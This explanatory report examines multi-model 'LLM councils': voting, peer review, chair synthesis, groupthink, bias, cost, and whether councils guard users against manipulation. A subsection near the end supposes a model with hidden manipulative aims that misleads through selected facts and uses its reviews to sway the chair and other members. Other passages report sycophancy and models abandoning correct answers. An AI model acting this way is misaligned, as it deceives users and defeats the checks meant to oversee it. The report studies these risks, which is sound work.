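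The size of the majority is more useful. If each independent adviser is right with probability $p$ and the winning answer leads by $m$ votes, the odds that it is right are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^m \text{ to } 1.$$

Fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 93.8% of the time. When they split 8 to 6, the majority is right 84.5% of the time, so it is sensible for a user who sees that split to trust the answer somewhat less. But this calculation assumes that the advisers' errors are independent, so it would make a unanimous panel of real models look far more reliable than it is. A company that wanted to show users a percentage would have to calculate it from how often its own council had been right after similar splits.

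Asking the same models a second question can reveal some of the mistakes they agree on. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the error can be detected without knowing the right answer. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. Some of the models were very small, and they answered yes or no without reasoning, so current chatbots would probably do better. The check misses any error that both models make consistently, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

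## Do councils answer better than the best single model?

Besides voting, the members of a full council can criticise one another's answers, and its chair can combine the best parts. Whether this makes the council better depends on what it is compared with. Beating its average member matters to someone who would otherwise pick a chatbot at random, while beating its best member matters to a company that already knows which model that is. A council can also be compared with one strong model given the same amount of computing, which that model could use to answer the question several times. This last comparison is the most useful for deciding whether a council is worth the extra computing, but researchers make it least often.

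### Research questions without web access

*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a design called Standard Council on 100 research tasks from DRACO, a set that Perplexity published. One task is to analyze New Zealand's structural steel market, and another is to work out how investigative journalists in the Balkans should insure themselves. The models had to answer from memory.

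GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote an answer. Grok 4.6, as chair, first took notes on the answers, then wrote a final answer in a separate step where it saw only the question and those notes. A DeepSeek model judged each answer without seeing which system had produced it, using 16 to 77 criteria specific to the question. Some criteria took points off for faults, and a perfect answer would score 100.

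| System | Average score | Council's lead (points) | Plausible range of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Council | 70.98 | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.52 | 0.47 | −0.69 to 1.61 |
| Grok merging the three answers in one step | 69.12 | 1.87 | 0.33 to 3.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.81 | 6.18 | 4.54 to 7.70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.65 | 8.34 | 6.56 to 10.16 |
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.19 | 20.79 | 15.12 to 28.88 |

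The council beat its average member by five points but did no better than its best member, Claude. It scored higher than Claude on 49 questions, lower on 49, and the same on two. It generated about three times as much text as Claude alone, counting the members' answers and the analyst's notes. Wu and colleagues did not test how well Claude would have done alone if it had generated that much text.

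The most encouraging part of the result is that Grok, which scored far below every council member on its own, produced answers as good as Claude's when it served as analyst and writer, so a chair apparently doesn't have to be the strongest model.

The council's lead over one-step merging is doubtful because the Grok version labels on their answers didn't always match. The council's answers were all labeled "grok-4.6-build". The one-step answers, which the researchers collected three days later, had the same label on 68 questions but "grok-4.6" on the other 32. On the 68 questions with matching labels, one-step merging beat the council by 1.69 points, with a plausible range of 0.62 to 2.80. The council's overall lead came entirely from the other 32, where it won 29 times and led by about 9.4 points on average.

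A difference between the two versions of Grok could explain this better than the analyst's notes do. But the labels don't show whether the underlying model changed, and the researchers split the questions only after collecting the data. A fair test would run both methods on the same version with the same budget. In this study, the council's two merging steps used three times as much output as the single step.

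The council did best when its members contributed different information. It scored 88.1 on the steel question, where the best member scored 81.7. Its answer used GPT's table of employment by year, with a warning that the figures were estimates, and included Claude's suggestion for working around a gap in the official statistics. On the insurance question it scored 57.4, slightly below all three members. The analyst had refused to rank insurers without comparing the wording of their policies, and the judge marked the answer down for lacking a firm ranking. The judge checked for expected content and could not look anything up, so it could mark an answer down for reasonable caution.

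Microsoft also used DRACO to promote Critique, in which one company's model reviews a report drafted by another's. It announced that Researcher with Critique had scored 13.88% higher than Perplexity's Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6. That is a relative improvement, so the gap in points was smaller. The 13.88% also doesn't measure how much a second model improves a report, because the two products had different search tools, instructions and models, any of which could have contributed to the lead.

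### Karpathy's council on eye disease

In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) adapted Karpathy's program to diagnose eye disease. They used 100 cases that specialists had invented, each with a patient's history and examination findings. Each model gave a diagnosis, four alternatives and five next steps.

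The researchers built three councils of four models each. One had the companies' most capable models, such as GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, another had faster and cheaper versions, and the third had models that anyone can download. Claude Opus 4.6, which was not on any council, compared the answers with the specialists' answers. It judged whether the diagnosis was right and whether following the answer could harm a patient because it gave bad advice or left out a necessary step.

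| | Most capable models | Faster models | Downloadable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct diagnoses** | | | |
| Council | 95% | 96% | 91% |
| Average member | 90.8% | 86.5% | 83.2% |
| Best member | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| **Potentially harmful answers** | | | |
| Council | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| Average member | 22.5% | 31.8% | 38.5% |
| Safest member | 7% | 9% | 28% |

Misaghi and colleagues mainly compare the councils with their average members, and those gains are large. All three councils made fewer wrong diagnoses and gave potentially harmful answers about half as often. The advantage mostly disappears when the councils are compared with their best members. Each council's accuracy was within one percentage point of its best member's. GPT-5.2 gave fewer harmful answers than its council, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 Pro was also slightly safer than its council,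 but that difference could be due to chance.

The council of downloadable models is a possible exception, since it was safer than any of its members. But when OpenAI's o4-mini judged the same answers, it rated 36% of the council's as harmful, compared with 32% of those from GLM 4.7, one of its members. The two judges disagreed about harm in nearly a fifth of all answers, so small differences in these rates mean little.

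As with voting, the main benefit was for someone who didn't know which model to trust. For example, a hospital that happened to pick Claude Haiku 4.5 would have got potentially harmful answers in 55% of cases.

Of the councils' harmful answers, 60% were harmful only because they left something out, compared with 45% for individual models. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that consensus may discard findings that the members don't agree on. But the councils gave so many fewer harmful answers that they still left out something necessary less often than a typical member did, in about 13% of all answers compared with 24%.

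### Spending the same budget in other ways

The fairest test of a council is whether a simpler method does as well with the same amount of computing. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to use extra computing to check a claim: using a larger model, asking the same model five times, and dividing the work among several roles.

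They gave every system the same 300 real claims and, for each claim, the same evidence mixed with passages about other claims. A system could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was not enough to decide.

In the design with several roles, called a Tribunal, two models separately proposed quotations for or against the claim. Ordinary code checked that the quotations were real, and an auditor model read each one without knowing which side the quotation was supposed to help. Code then worked out the verdict from the findings the auditor had confirmed, or abstained if there were none.

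| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Text processed per claim (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, asked once | 186 | 3,754 |
| Larger model from the same family, asked once | 156 | 3,824 |
| Small model, majority of five answers | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal with the small model in every role | 164 | 17,244 |
| Small model, overruled whenever the Tribunal reached a verdict | 195 | About 21,000 |

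Asking the small model five times worked as well as combining it with the Tribunal, and cost slightly less. On its own, the Tribunal did worse than a single answer from the small model, mainly because it abstained on almost half of the claims. A version with models from three families got 161 claims right, so mixing families didn't fix this.

The larger model did surprisingly poorly, apparently because it was stricter. One claim named two men who had been jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The small model accepted the claim, as the professional fact-checkers had, while the larger one answered that it couldn't be verified. When the larger model reached a verdict, it was right slightly more often than the small one (81% compared with 75%). The researchers had also developed the instructions using the small model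 and switched off step-by-step reasoning in all the models. The study therefore shows that paying more for a larger model doesn't always give better results, but it doesn't show that smaller models are better fact-checkers.

Other equal-budget experiments that Pavlíček and colleagues review are also discouraging for elaborate designs. In one, researchers gave a single model and five multi-agent designs the same limit on reasoning, and the single model was the best or indistinguishable from the best. The multi-agent designs became competitive only when the text the models had to read was heavily corrupted. In another experiment, debate scored 1.3 points higher than repeated answers for the same computing time, a difference that could be due to chance. Every arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model there did worse than one answer from a 70-billion-parameter model in the same family. The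 second experiment used copies of one model, so a council with more varied members might do better.

### What does the review stage add?

Council members can be useful reviewers if the system asks them in the right way. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) had four small models answer questions and then score all the answers. The system returned the answer with the highest average score, and no chair rewrote it. Across four sets of questions, this method averaged 67.4, compared with 62.7 for the best single model and 54.2 for picking an answer at random.

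Most of the council's gain over the best single model, Qwen2.5, came from trivia questions, where Qwen2.5 scored 62.5 and Llama 3.1 scored 75.3. Someone who used the best model for each kind of question would have averaged 65.9, about 1.5 points less than the council. But people ask a chatbot all kinds of questions and seldom know which model is strongest on each, so the larger gain over Qwen2.5 may be closer to what they would get.

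The way reviewers saw the answers made a big difference. On a smaller sample, the method averaged 59.7 when reviewers scored each answer alone, and 66.8 when they scored answers in groups of three and then saw each group again in reverse order. Models tend to favour answers near the beginning or end of a list. Reversing the order helps cancel this out, but Karpathy's program doesn't do it.

Reviewers may also favour their own answers. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which models preferred summaries they had written themselves, and a judge could favour a debater that ran on the same model. Members of Karpathy's council often ranked another answer first, but they could still have favoured their own, for example by ranking it second when it should have come last. Besides ignoring members' scores for their own answers, a council can reduce the problem by using a chair that isn't a member,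 as Wu and colleagues did.

Reviewers may also reward the wrong qualities. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers. The AI reviewers agreed with one another too much, and having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores. If council members behave the same way, a polished answer could beat a more accurate one, and a unanimous ranking would be weak evidence of quality.

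Discussion is riskier than review because members can abandon right answers. Chen and colleagues also tested a debate in which the small models revised their answers over two rounds and then voted. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the debate got 47.3% right. Picking one model's answer at random got 52.2%, and choosing the answer most similar to the others, without any discussion, got 61.0%. But on easier arithmetic, debate did slightly better than the best single model.

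Earlier research that Pavlíček and colleagues summarise also found that a majority vote on the models' first answers accounted for most of the benefit people had credited to debate, and that longer debates often lowered accuracy. In one experiment, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

Members of Karpathy's council don't revise their answers, which avoids this failure, but the chair can still discard a correct answer. In the eye-disease trial, Gemini 3 Pro and its council each correctly diagnosed four cases that the other got wrong.

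### Do councils lose the best ideas?

Committees of people often remove whatever is unusual from a proposal. In *LLM councils show groupthink*, Krishnan (2026) tested whether councils of models do the same, using eight strategy problems and eight writing tasks. He compared a model that blended the members' answers, a council with peer review and a chair, and a selector that picked one whole answer.

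Krishnan used a model to break each answer into separate ideas and group the ones that meant the same thing. Two judges then rated the ideas without knowing which model had produced them or whether a council had kept them. One highly rated idea was for a company that had lost some customer data to ask customers to confirm doubtful details, such as their shipping address, the next time they logged in.

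| Method | Share of good ideas from only one model that survived |
|---|---|
| Blending the answers | 22% |
| Peer review and a chair | 24% |
| Picking one whole answer | 37% |

Both ways of merging the answers lost about three quarters of the good ideas that only one member had. Peer review barely helped, and it kept more of the good ideas that several members had raised, about a third. Krishnan compares this to 1980s research by Stasser and Titus, which found that groups of people spend more time discussing information that several members already know than information that only one has.

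The comparison with the selector is the most informative. An answer picked at random from three would contain about a third of the ideas found in only one of them. The merged answers kept a smaller share, so they had fewer unusual ideas than a typical single answer. But the experiment had only 16 tasks and few shared ideas. A final answer can't include everything, and Krishnan found that the merged versions usually read better.

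Wu and colleagues' council lost fewer such details. It met 51% of the criteria that only one member had met, whereas a randomly chosen member would have met a third of them. The difference may come from the instructions, which told the analyst to keep useful contributions that only one member had made. The tasks also had a list of expected content, which favours thorough answers, while a writing task may need one strong idea. A council's instructions could therefore reduce groupthink, but someone who wants an original answer may do better reading the members' answers separately.

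### Social bias

Councils could also reduce stereotyping if different models have different biases. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration*, tested this with questions that don't give enough information to answer them. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the model has to say which of them is uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that it's impossible to tell.

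If a model gives $N$ answers, of which $n$ are neutral and $b$ follow the stereotype, its bias score is

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\left(\frac{2b}{N-n}-1\right).$$

The first factor is how often the model guesses, and the second is how far its guesses lean towards the stereotype. For example, if 60 of 100 answers are neutral, 30 follow the stereotype and 10 go against it, the score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A score of zero means no overall lean.

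The researchers trained a model to choose committee members for each question from a pool of more than 50 models. A single chosen model scored 0.25 for age bias. The score fell to 0.10 with a committee of seven, in which a coordinator proposed an answer and the others voted on it. Plain voting also helped. Debate often produced the lowest scores but used about 27 times as much computing as a single model. Passing the question down a chain of models, each seeing the earlier answers, could increase bias. With the least biased models first, the age bias score rose from 0.33 with three models to 0.41 with seven.

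Whether the collective system beats the best single model is much less clear. Its average score across eight kinds of bias was 0.095, where closer to zero is better, compared with 0.104 for Llama-3.3-70B, which did better on four of the eight. Du and colleagues also list scores for the individual models in their pool, and some are much closer to zero, including a small Qwen model that averaged about 0.02. The two sets of scores may come from different tests, but they make it hard to conclude that a user needs a council to avoid stereotypes. A model could also do well on this test by always declining to answer, which would be unhelpful when a question contains enough information to answer it.

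### Which questions suit a council?

Questions with several parts suit a council best, because one member can supply what another leaves out. In the eye-disease trial, the council of the most capable models gave a complete treatment plan in 80% of cases, compared with 65% for its average member. But GPT-5.2 Pro alone did so in 90%, so even on these questions a council helps only if users don't know which member is best.

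Councils have not been shown to help with obscure facts that no member can provide. Six DRACO tasks require hard-to-find facts, and on these Standard Council averaged 44.2, slightly below GPT and Gemini. Across all 100 tasks, it met only 2.3% of the criteria that every member had missed. A web search would probably help more with obscure facts than another model answering without one.

Among the stronger models that companies would put in a chatbot, the complete councils tested so far have mostly matched their best member. The clearest gains over the best member come from Chen and colleagues' small models, which improved by 1.6 points on trivia and 2.8 on following instructions by choosing among complete answers. For questions with a single answer that a program can check or compare, a vote or repeated attempts by one model may provide most of a council's benefit at lower cost.

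## Would a council protect people from manipulation?

Testing the accuracy of a council's answers cannot show whether it protects people from manipulation, because a chatbot can manipulate someone without stating anything false, for example by praising a sponsor's product and leaving out a cheaper one. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would show this, in which some people consult a manipulative assistant, others consult a council that includes it, and researchers compare what the two groups believe or buy.

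The best evidence so far comes from experiments with single chatbots and comparisons between models. A council can expose an influence only if at least one member is free of it. That is likely when one company slants its own model, but less likely when outsiders plant false material, all the members flatter the user, or people gradually stop thinking for themselves.

### A slant from one company

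*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how strongly a company could steer its customers. The researchers asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a real catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
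|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, but told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The experiment used five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and found no reliable difference between them, so any of these companies could apparently steer its users this way.

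A council should do well here. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so a rival's model without the secret instruction would have had no reason to favour them. A simple test would be to add a group that also sees three other models' suggestions.

Models often recommend different products even when nobody is steering them. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) put 215 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Claude. Of the brands that either one recommended, both recommended only about 35%. Repeating a question to the same chatbot produced an overlap of only 50% to 61%. A shopper who sees two models disagree about headphones therefore learns very little about whether someone paid for one of the answers.

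A slant is easier to see across many answers than in one. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to recommend brands in 42 categories. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their recommendations of an AI assistant, while other companies' models named it in 15%. A user comparing a few answers would probably see an ordinary difference of opinion, but an auditor with thousands of answers would not. Parikh found no such favouritism for other products. For example, Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than rival models did.

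Models differ most clearly on political questions where a government has an interest in the answer. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 disputes. Only DeepSeek, the one Chinese model, took the Chinese government's side on minority rights, Xinjiang and the South China Sea. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions in Chinese about Chinese politics. The four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, and the five others 0% to 2.8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Most of these models date from 2023, and the comparison can't prove that regulation caused the difference. But a council with models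 from several countries would very probably have exposed the false answer about Liu.

A council can also get round one model's refusal. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, tested 10 models in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* It asked them for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. On average they refused 34% of requests about five places that punish such criticism and 14% of requests about five that don't. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of the requests about the restrictive places, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none. Models from the same company also differed, since Gemini 3 Pro refused 30%. A user with access to several models would at least learn that the request could be met.

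Sudden interference at one company should also stand out in a council. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

### Slants that the members share

Rivals can still lean the same way without any agreement between them. Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen political questions to six models for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, limiting each answer to 30 words. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time.

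In a council of these models, only Gemini would usually give both sides, and a chair that followed the majority might drop what only Gemini had included. However, OpenAI could not reproduce the test's result, and Anthropic objected that people rarely ask for such short answers. The Decoder also notes that some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer isn't always biased.

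Adding Grok to a council might make it more politically balanced but less accurate. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while those from Grok mostly leaned right. Grok also made a factual error in nearly 52% of its answers about elections, compared with about 36% for the four chatbots together.

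*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt that more models would fix a political slant. The study had 11 models write passages for, against and neutral on 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against. The language of the request accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, the topic for 26% and the model for only 12%. Systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences between the ten requests on the same topic, so wording mattered more than language, topic and model combined.

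In a second test, an AI judge checked whether the models argued equally well for both sides. It rated 14.5% of the pairs of arguments uneven, most often on gender, immigration and climate change, and all 11 models leaned the same way. On those subjects, a council would present the models' shared slant as a consensus.

Models also partly share preferences between brands. When Parikh asked models to name a running shoe, they usually said Nike, but when asked to recommend one, models from every major company tended to say Brooks. Across the categories, 60% to 69% of recommendations went to the most common brand. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose between one real skincare brand and nine invented ones with identical prices, ratings and ingredients. They picked the real brand in all 670 trials, so asking a second model would not help a new company with an equally good product.

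Models may share some of these preferences because developers often train one model on another's ratings of answers. Parikh studied Tulu, an open model trained on GPT-4o's ratings, and found that this stage of training moved its choices 8 percentage points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends, even though the ratings contained almost no comparisons of brands. One company's bias could therefore spread to its rivals' models through training data without the rivals intending it.

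### False material planted on the web

Outsiders who contact people directly bypass a council. The Arup employee could have asked several models about the fake video call, but only after becoming suspicious.

A council can help more when outsiders plant material for chatbots to find. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims from the news more than 28% of the time in January. How well a council would have done depends on whether the chatbots fell for the same claims, which that average doesn't show. The Decoder describes an earlier test, from August 2025, in which NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about the same Russian fabrication, that a Moldovan politician had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six repeated it as fact.

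Suppose a council had consisted of four of those ten chatbots, picked at random. In 45% of the possible councils, at least three of the four would have repeated the lie, so a majority vote would have been poor protection. All four would have repeated it in only 7%, so a user who read every answer would nearly always have found one that didn't. These figures are for a single lie, and a chatbot that didn't repeat it may not have contradicted it either.

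The danger is greatest on subjects where no honest source exists. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers made up ten harmless subjects, including a television show, published a few posts about each, and questioned ten AI search services daily for a week. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated its made-up details. Rickli and Knappe warn in *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition* that large numbers of AI agents could quickly fill such gaps in information with invented content, and that planted text can also enter models' training data.

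If every member of a council searches the same web, their matching answers may all rest on one planted page. A reviewer that checks citations would not necessarily help, because the page does support the claim. The reviewer would have to judge whether the page is trustworthy. All four chatbots in Forum AI's study routinely relied on foreign state-owned media, so models from different companies don't seem to be consistently selective about sources.

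Copying makes the problem worse, because a hundred websites can repeat one story. One defence is to trace copies to their origin and count them as a single report. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested this with AI judges deciding which news claims to accept. The defence lowered the share of true claims they accepted by about 2 percentage points with one model and 10 with another. True stories get copied too, and some judges apparently accepted them only when they were repeated.

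### Flattery and leading questions

Sycophancy is harder for a council to catch, because every member receives the same message. Suppose someone writes, "My sister is furious that I missed her wedding for a work trip. She's overreacting, isn't she?" The wording shows all four members which answer the user wants, and none of them has the sister's account.

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with people judged to be in the wrong 51% of the time. If a council's three members each did so independently at that rate, all three would side with the user in 13% of these cases, compared with 51% if they always reacted alike. Nobody seems to have published the real figure for a council. No experiment has tested whether a council makes people less sure of themselves after a quarrel, and a unanimous one could easily make them more sure.

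Changing the question may help more than changing the model. Amayuelas and colleagues' results suggest this, as do those of Alali and colleagues, who found that models tended to support the country whose language the question was in. A council could remove the user's opinion from the message before sending it to one member, or ask that member to answer as if the sister were asking. *Poli-Bias* (2026) uses a similar method to study international conflicts, describing the same scenario twice with the two countries swapped, so any difference in the answers must come from the names or from chance. Every model it tested treated countries in conflict more unevenly than invented ones.

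Such checks need only one model. They can't supply facts the user left out, such as a promise to be at the wedding.

### A model with aims of its own

The least tested danger is a model that manipulates people for reasons nobody gave it. Other council members might expose it if they don't share its aim. Costello and colleagues' experiments offer slight support for this, because GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theories that the other three models promoted. But those models were following or ignoring an instruction, and a model with a hidden aim might behave quite differently.

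A capable manipulator on the council would probably avoid statements that other members could refute. It could instead mislead with selected facts, or wait for a question on which the others knew little. In the reviewing stage, it could also use its criticisms to mislead the chair and, in a debate, to persuade other members to abandon right answers.

Models from different companies may also share an unwanted aim. Parikh cites research in which models picked up traits from other models that had generated their training data. If several companies train on one model's output, or use similar methods that reward similar bad behaviour, every member of a council could have the same fault. No experiment has yet put a model with its own manipulative aim on a council and measured the effect on the council's users.

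Even a successful council would protect people only from manipulation in the outputs it reviewed. A council that compares chatbot answers would not have reviewed the messages in AISI's cybersecurity incident, because a model sent them while working as an agent.

### Growing dependence

A council could make slow harm worse by making its answers seem more certain. Even one unreliable chatbot raised the confidence of Shaw and Nave's participants, and telling people that "all four models agree" might raise it further. Because the models' errors are correlated, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and people who trust it have even less reason to practise their own judgement.

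The Strategist's *Protecting truth in the era of AI mediation* describes how people on X call Grok into political arguments and post its answer as proof when it suits them. It argues that platforms should stop marketing AI assistants as neutral arbiters. A council of rival models looks even more neutral, so a slant shared by those models could carry more authority than the same slant in one chatbot.

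Councils might also narrow the range of views people hear. When four companies' chatbots each have their own users, some of the differences between the models carry over into what those users believe. Fewer of those differences would carry over if everyone got the same merged answer, especially given the groupthink that Krishnan found.

A council could also have the opposite effect. A council that regularly showed its members contradicting one another would remind people that fluent answers can be wrong, and Maynard expects people to become more vigilant when they keep seeing an AI's mistakes. No long trial has compared users of a council with users of a single chatbot, so we don't know which effect would be larger.

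### The chair as a weak point

Whoever controls the chair can undo most of this protection. The chair's summary can stress some answers, shorten others and leave out disagreements. If the company that runs the council instructs the chair to favour a sponsor's product, three unbiased members don't protect someone who reads only the final answer. Their presence may even do harm, because the user believes that several independent models chose the product. The same company usually also picks the members, writes their instructions and supplies their search results.

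Gentle emphasis could be enough to steer people's choices. In Salvi and colleagues' study, 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book when the chatbot promoting it was instructed to hide its aim. A council's chair could steer people in a similar way by describing one member's suggestion warmly and the others briefly.

Even an honest chair could share the members' preference for AI-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people and models chose between product descriptions written by humans and by AI. Five models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The analysis found no sign that models especially liked their own writing. The models are old, and the paper's author has a stake in the subject because they sell measurements of how AI systems describe brands. If newer models have the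 same taste, a seller who used AI to write a product page could appeal to all the members and the chair, and using a chair from a different company wouldn't help.

A plain majority vote removes the chair but hides minority answers as thoroughly as a chair could. Showing users each member's answer protects them better, because the chair can no longer hide a disagreement completely and anyone can check its summary against the answers. The company could still tamper with the members' instructions, so this safeguard works best if outsiders can put the same question to those models directly.

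### How many people would see the warning?

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company has steered one member of a council of four towards a bad financial product. Each of the other three members has a probability of 0.7 of contradicting it. If they do so independently, the probability that at least one contradicts it is

$$1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973.$$

If either all three contradict it or none does, the probability is only 0.7. But the chair leaves the disagreement out, so users see it only if they open a page that compares the members' answers.

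| Users who open the comparison | See a contradiction if members are independent | See a contradiction if members move together |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.3% | 70% |
| One in two | 49% | 35% |
| One in ten | 9.7% | 7% |
| One in a hundred | 1% | 0.7% |

When one user in ten looks, making the members fully independent raises the share who are warned from 7% to 9.7%. Getting two users in ten to look would raise it from 7% to 14%. The last row may be the most realistic, since people open the sources under Google's AI summaries about as rarely as users look in that row. Putting the contradiction in the answer itself would show it to almost everyone who reads the answer.

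Most of these warnings would have nothing to do with manipulation. Suppose the company steers 100 answers out of 10,000, and at least one member contradicts 30% of the 9,900 honest answers. If the members were independent, at least one would contradict about 97 of the steered answers and 2,970 of the honest ones, so only about 3% of the warnings would concern steering. Some of the others would catch ordinary mistakes, but the user couldn't tell which was which.

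People who see a warning may still not act on it. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book without a warning or labels, compared with 55.5% when there was a warning and a label on every sponsored book, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who preferred their book to a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points. A contradiction might work better than a label because it comes with a reason and an alternative, but nobody has tested that.

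The few people who open the comparison could still protect the rest. If a million people asked about the product, one in ten opened the comparison and the members moved together, 70,000 people would see a contradiction. Each of them might dismiss it, but a journalist or auditor who collected the answers could notice that one company's model kept recommending a product that competitors' models advised against. That would work only while the members' original answers could still be inspected, and it would come too late for the first buyers.

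## What would it take to make a council the default?

With a default council, someone could type a question into an ordinary chatbot and get an answer based on several companies' models, without requesting a council or changing a setting. The answer would include any important disagreement between the models, and users could turn the council off.

Nobody seems to have set out this proposal in full, but most of the parts exist. Karpathy's program has the members and the chair, and Microsoft's Critique apparently ran by default for about a month. *Council Mode* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter that picks out greetings and other trivial messages, which get a direct answer. In this design, an earlier version of the team's Standard Council, everything else goes to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a ByteDance model merges their answers. A chatbot company could make a council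 the default by putting this arrangement behind its normal text box.

Writers who favour councils tend to reserve them for important questions. Stothers argues that several AI voices that challenge one another are better than one for high-stakes decisions. *When One Model Isn’t Enough (and You Know It)*, an essay for software developers, calls a council a "costly tool you reach for on purpose, not by default".

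### Cost and delay

AI companies charge developers by the token, which is a word or part of one. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The stronger GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40, as does the model described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Google Cloud has charged $4 and $20 for Gemini 4 Argon since a half-price promotion ended on 30 November. OpenAI charges business customers only $0.20 and $1.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which became the default on ChatGPT's free plan in August.

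The table assumes the question and instructions take up 200 tokens, and every answer, review or set of notes is 600 tokens long, about 450 words. It also assumes members work at the same time and each write 60 tokens a second. In Wu and colleagues' tests, models averaged roughly 45 to 70 tokens a second.

| Design | Model calls | Cost with small models | Cost with mid-priced models | Cost with top models | Answer starts after | Answer ends after |
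|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 0.08¢ | 0.6¢ | 2.6¢ | 0 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Draft and one reviewer, who rewrites it | 2 | 0.16¢ | 1.4¢ | 5.6¢ | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Three members, an analyst and a writer | 5 | 0.43¢ | 3.7¢ | 14.7¢ | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Four members who review each other, and a chair | 9 | 0.97¢ | 8.6¢ | 34.6¢ | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |

The four-member council makes nine calls but costs about 13 times as much as a single answer, because each reviewer reads all four answers and the chair reads the answers and the reviews. Reasoning adds to the cost because companies bill it as output. If every call also wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the mid-priced council would cost about 36 cents and take three minutes. OpenAI also charges a cent per web search, so four members that each searched once would add 4 cents.

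These small costs per answer add up to a lot for a free service. Someone who asks ten questions a week would cost about 40 cents a year with one small model, 85 cents with a draft and a reviewer, $2.23 with the five-call council and $5.05 with the nine-call council. ChatGPT's ads were earning at most about a dollar per user per year in August, which could cover the reviewed draft but neither council. With mid-priced models, the nine-call council would cost $45 a year, almost half the price of a year's Go subscription. A company can run its own model for less than the list price, but it would have to pay its rivals for answers from their models.

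Long reports cost much more. Wu and colleagues did not record what they paid, but at today's top prices the text processed for one Standard Council report would cost about $3.12, compared with $0.97 for Claude alone. Claude took nearly six minutes per report, while the council would have taken about 14 minutes, even with its members working at the same time.

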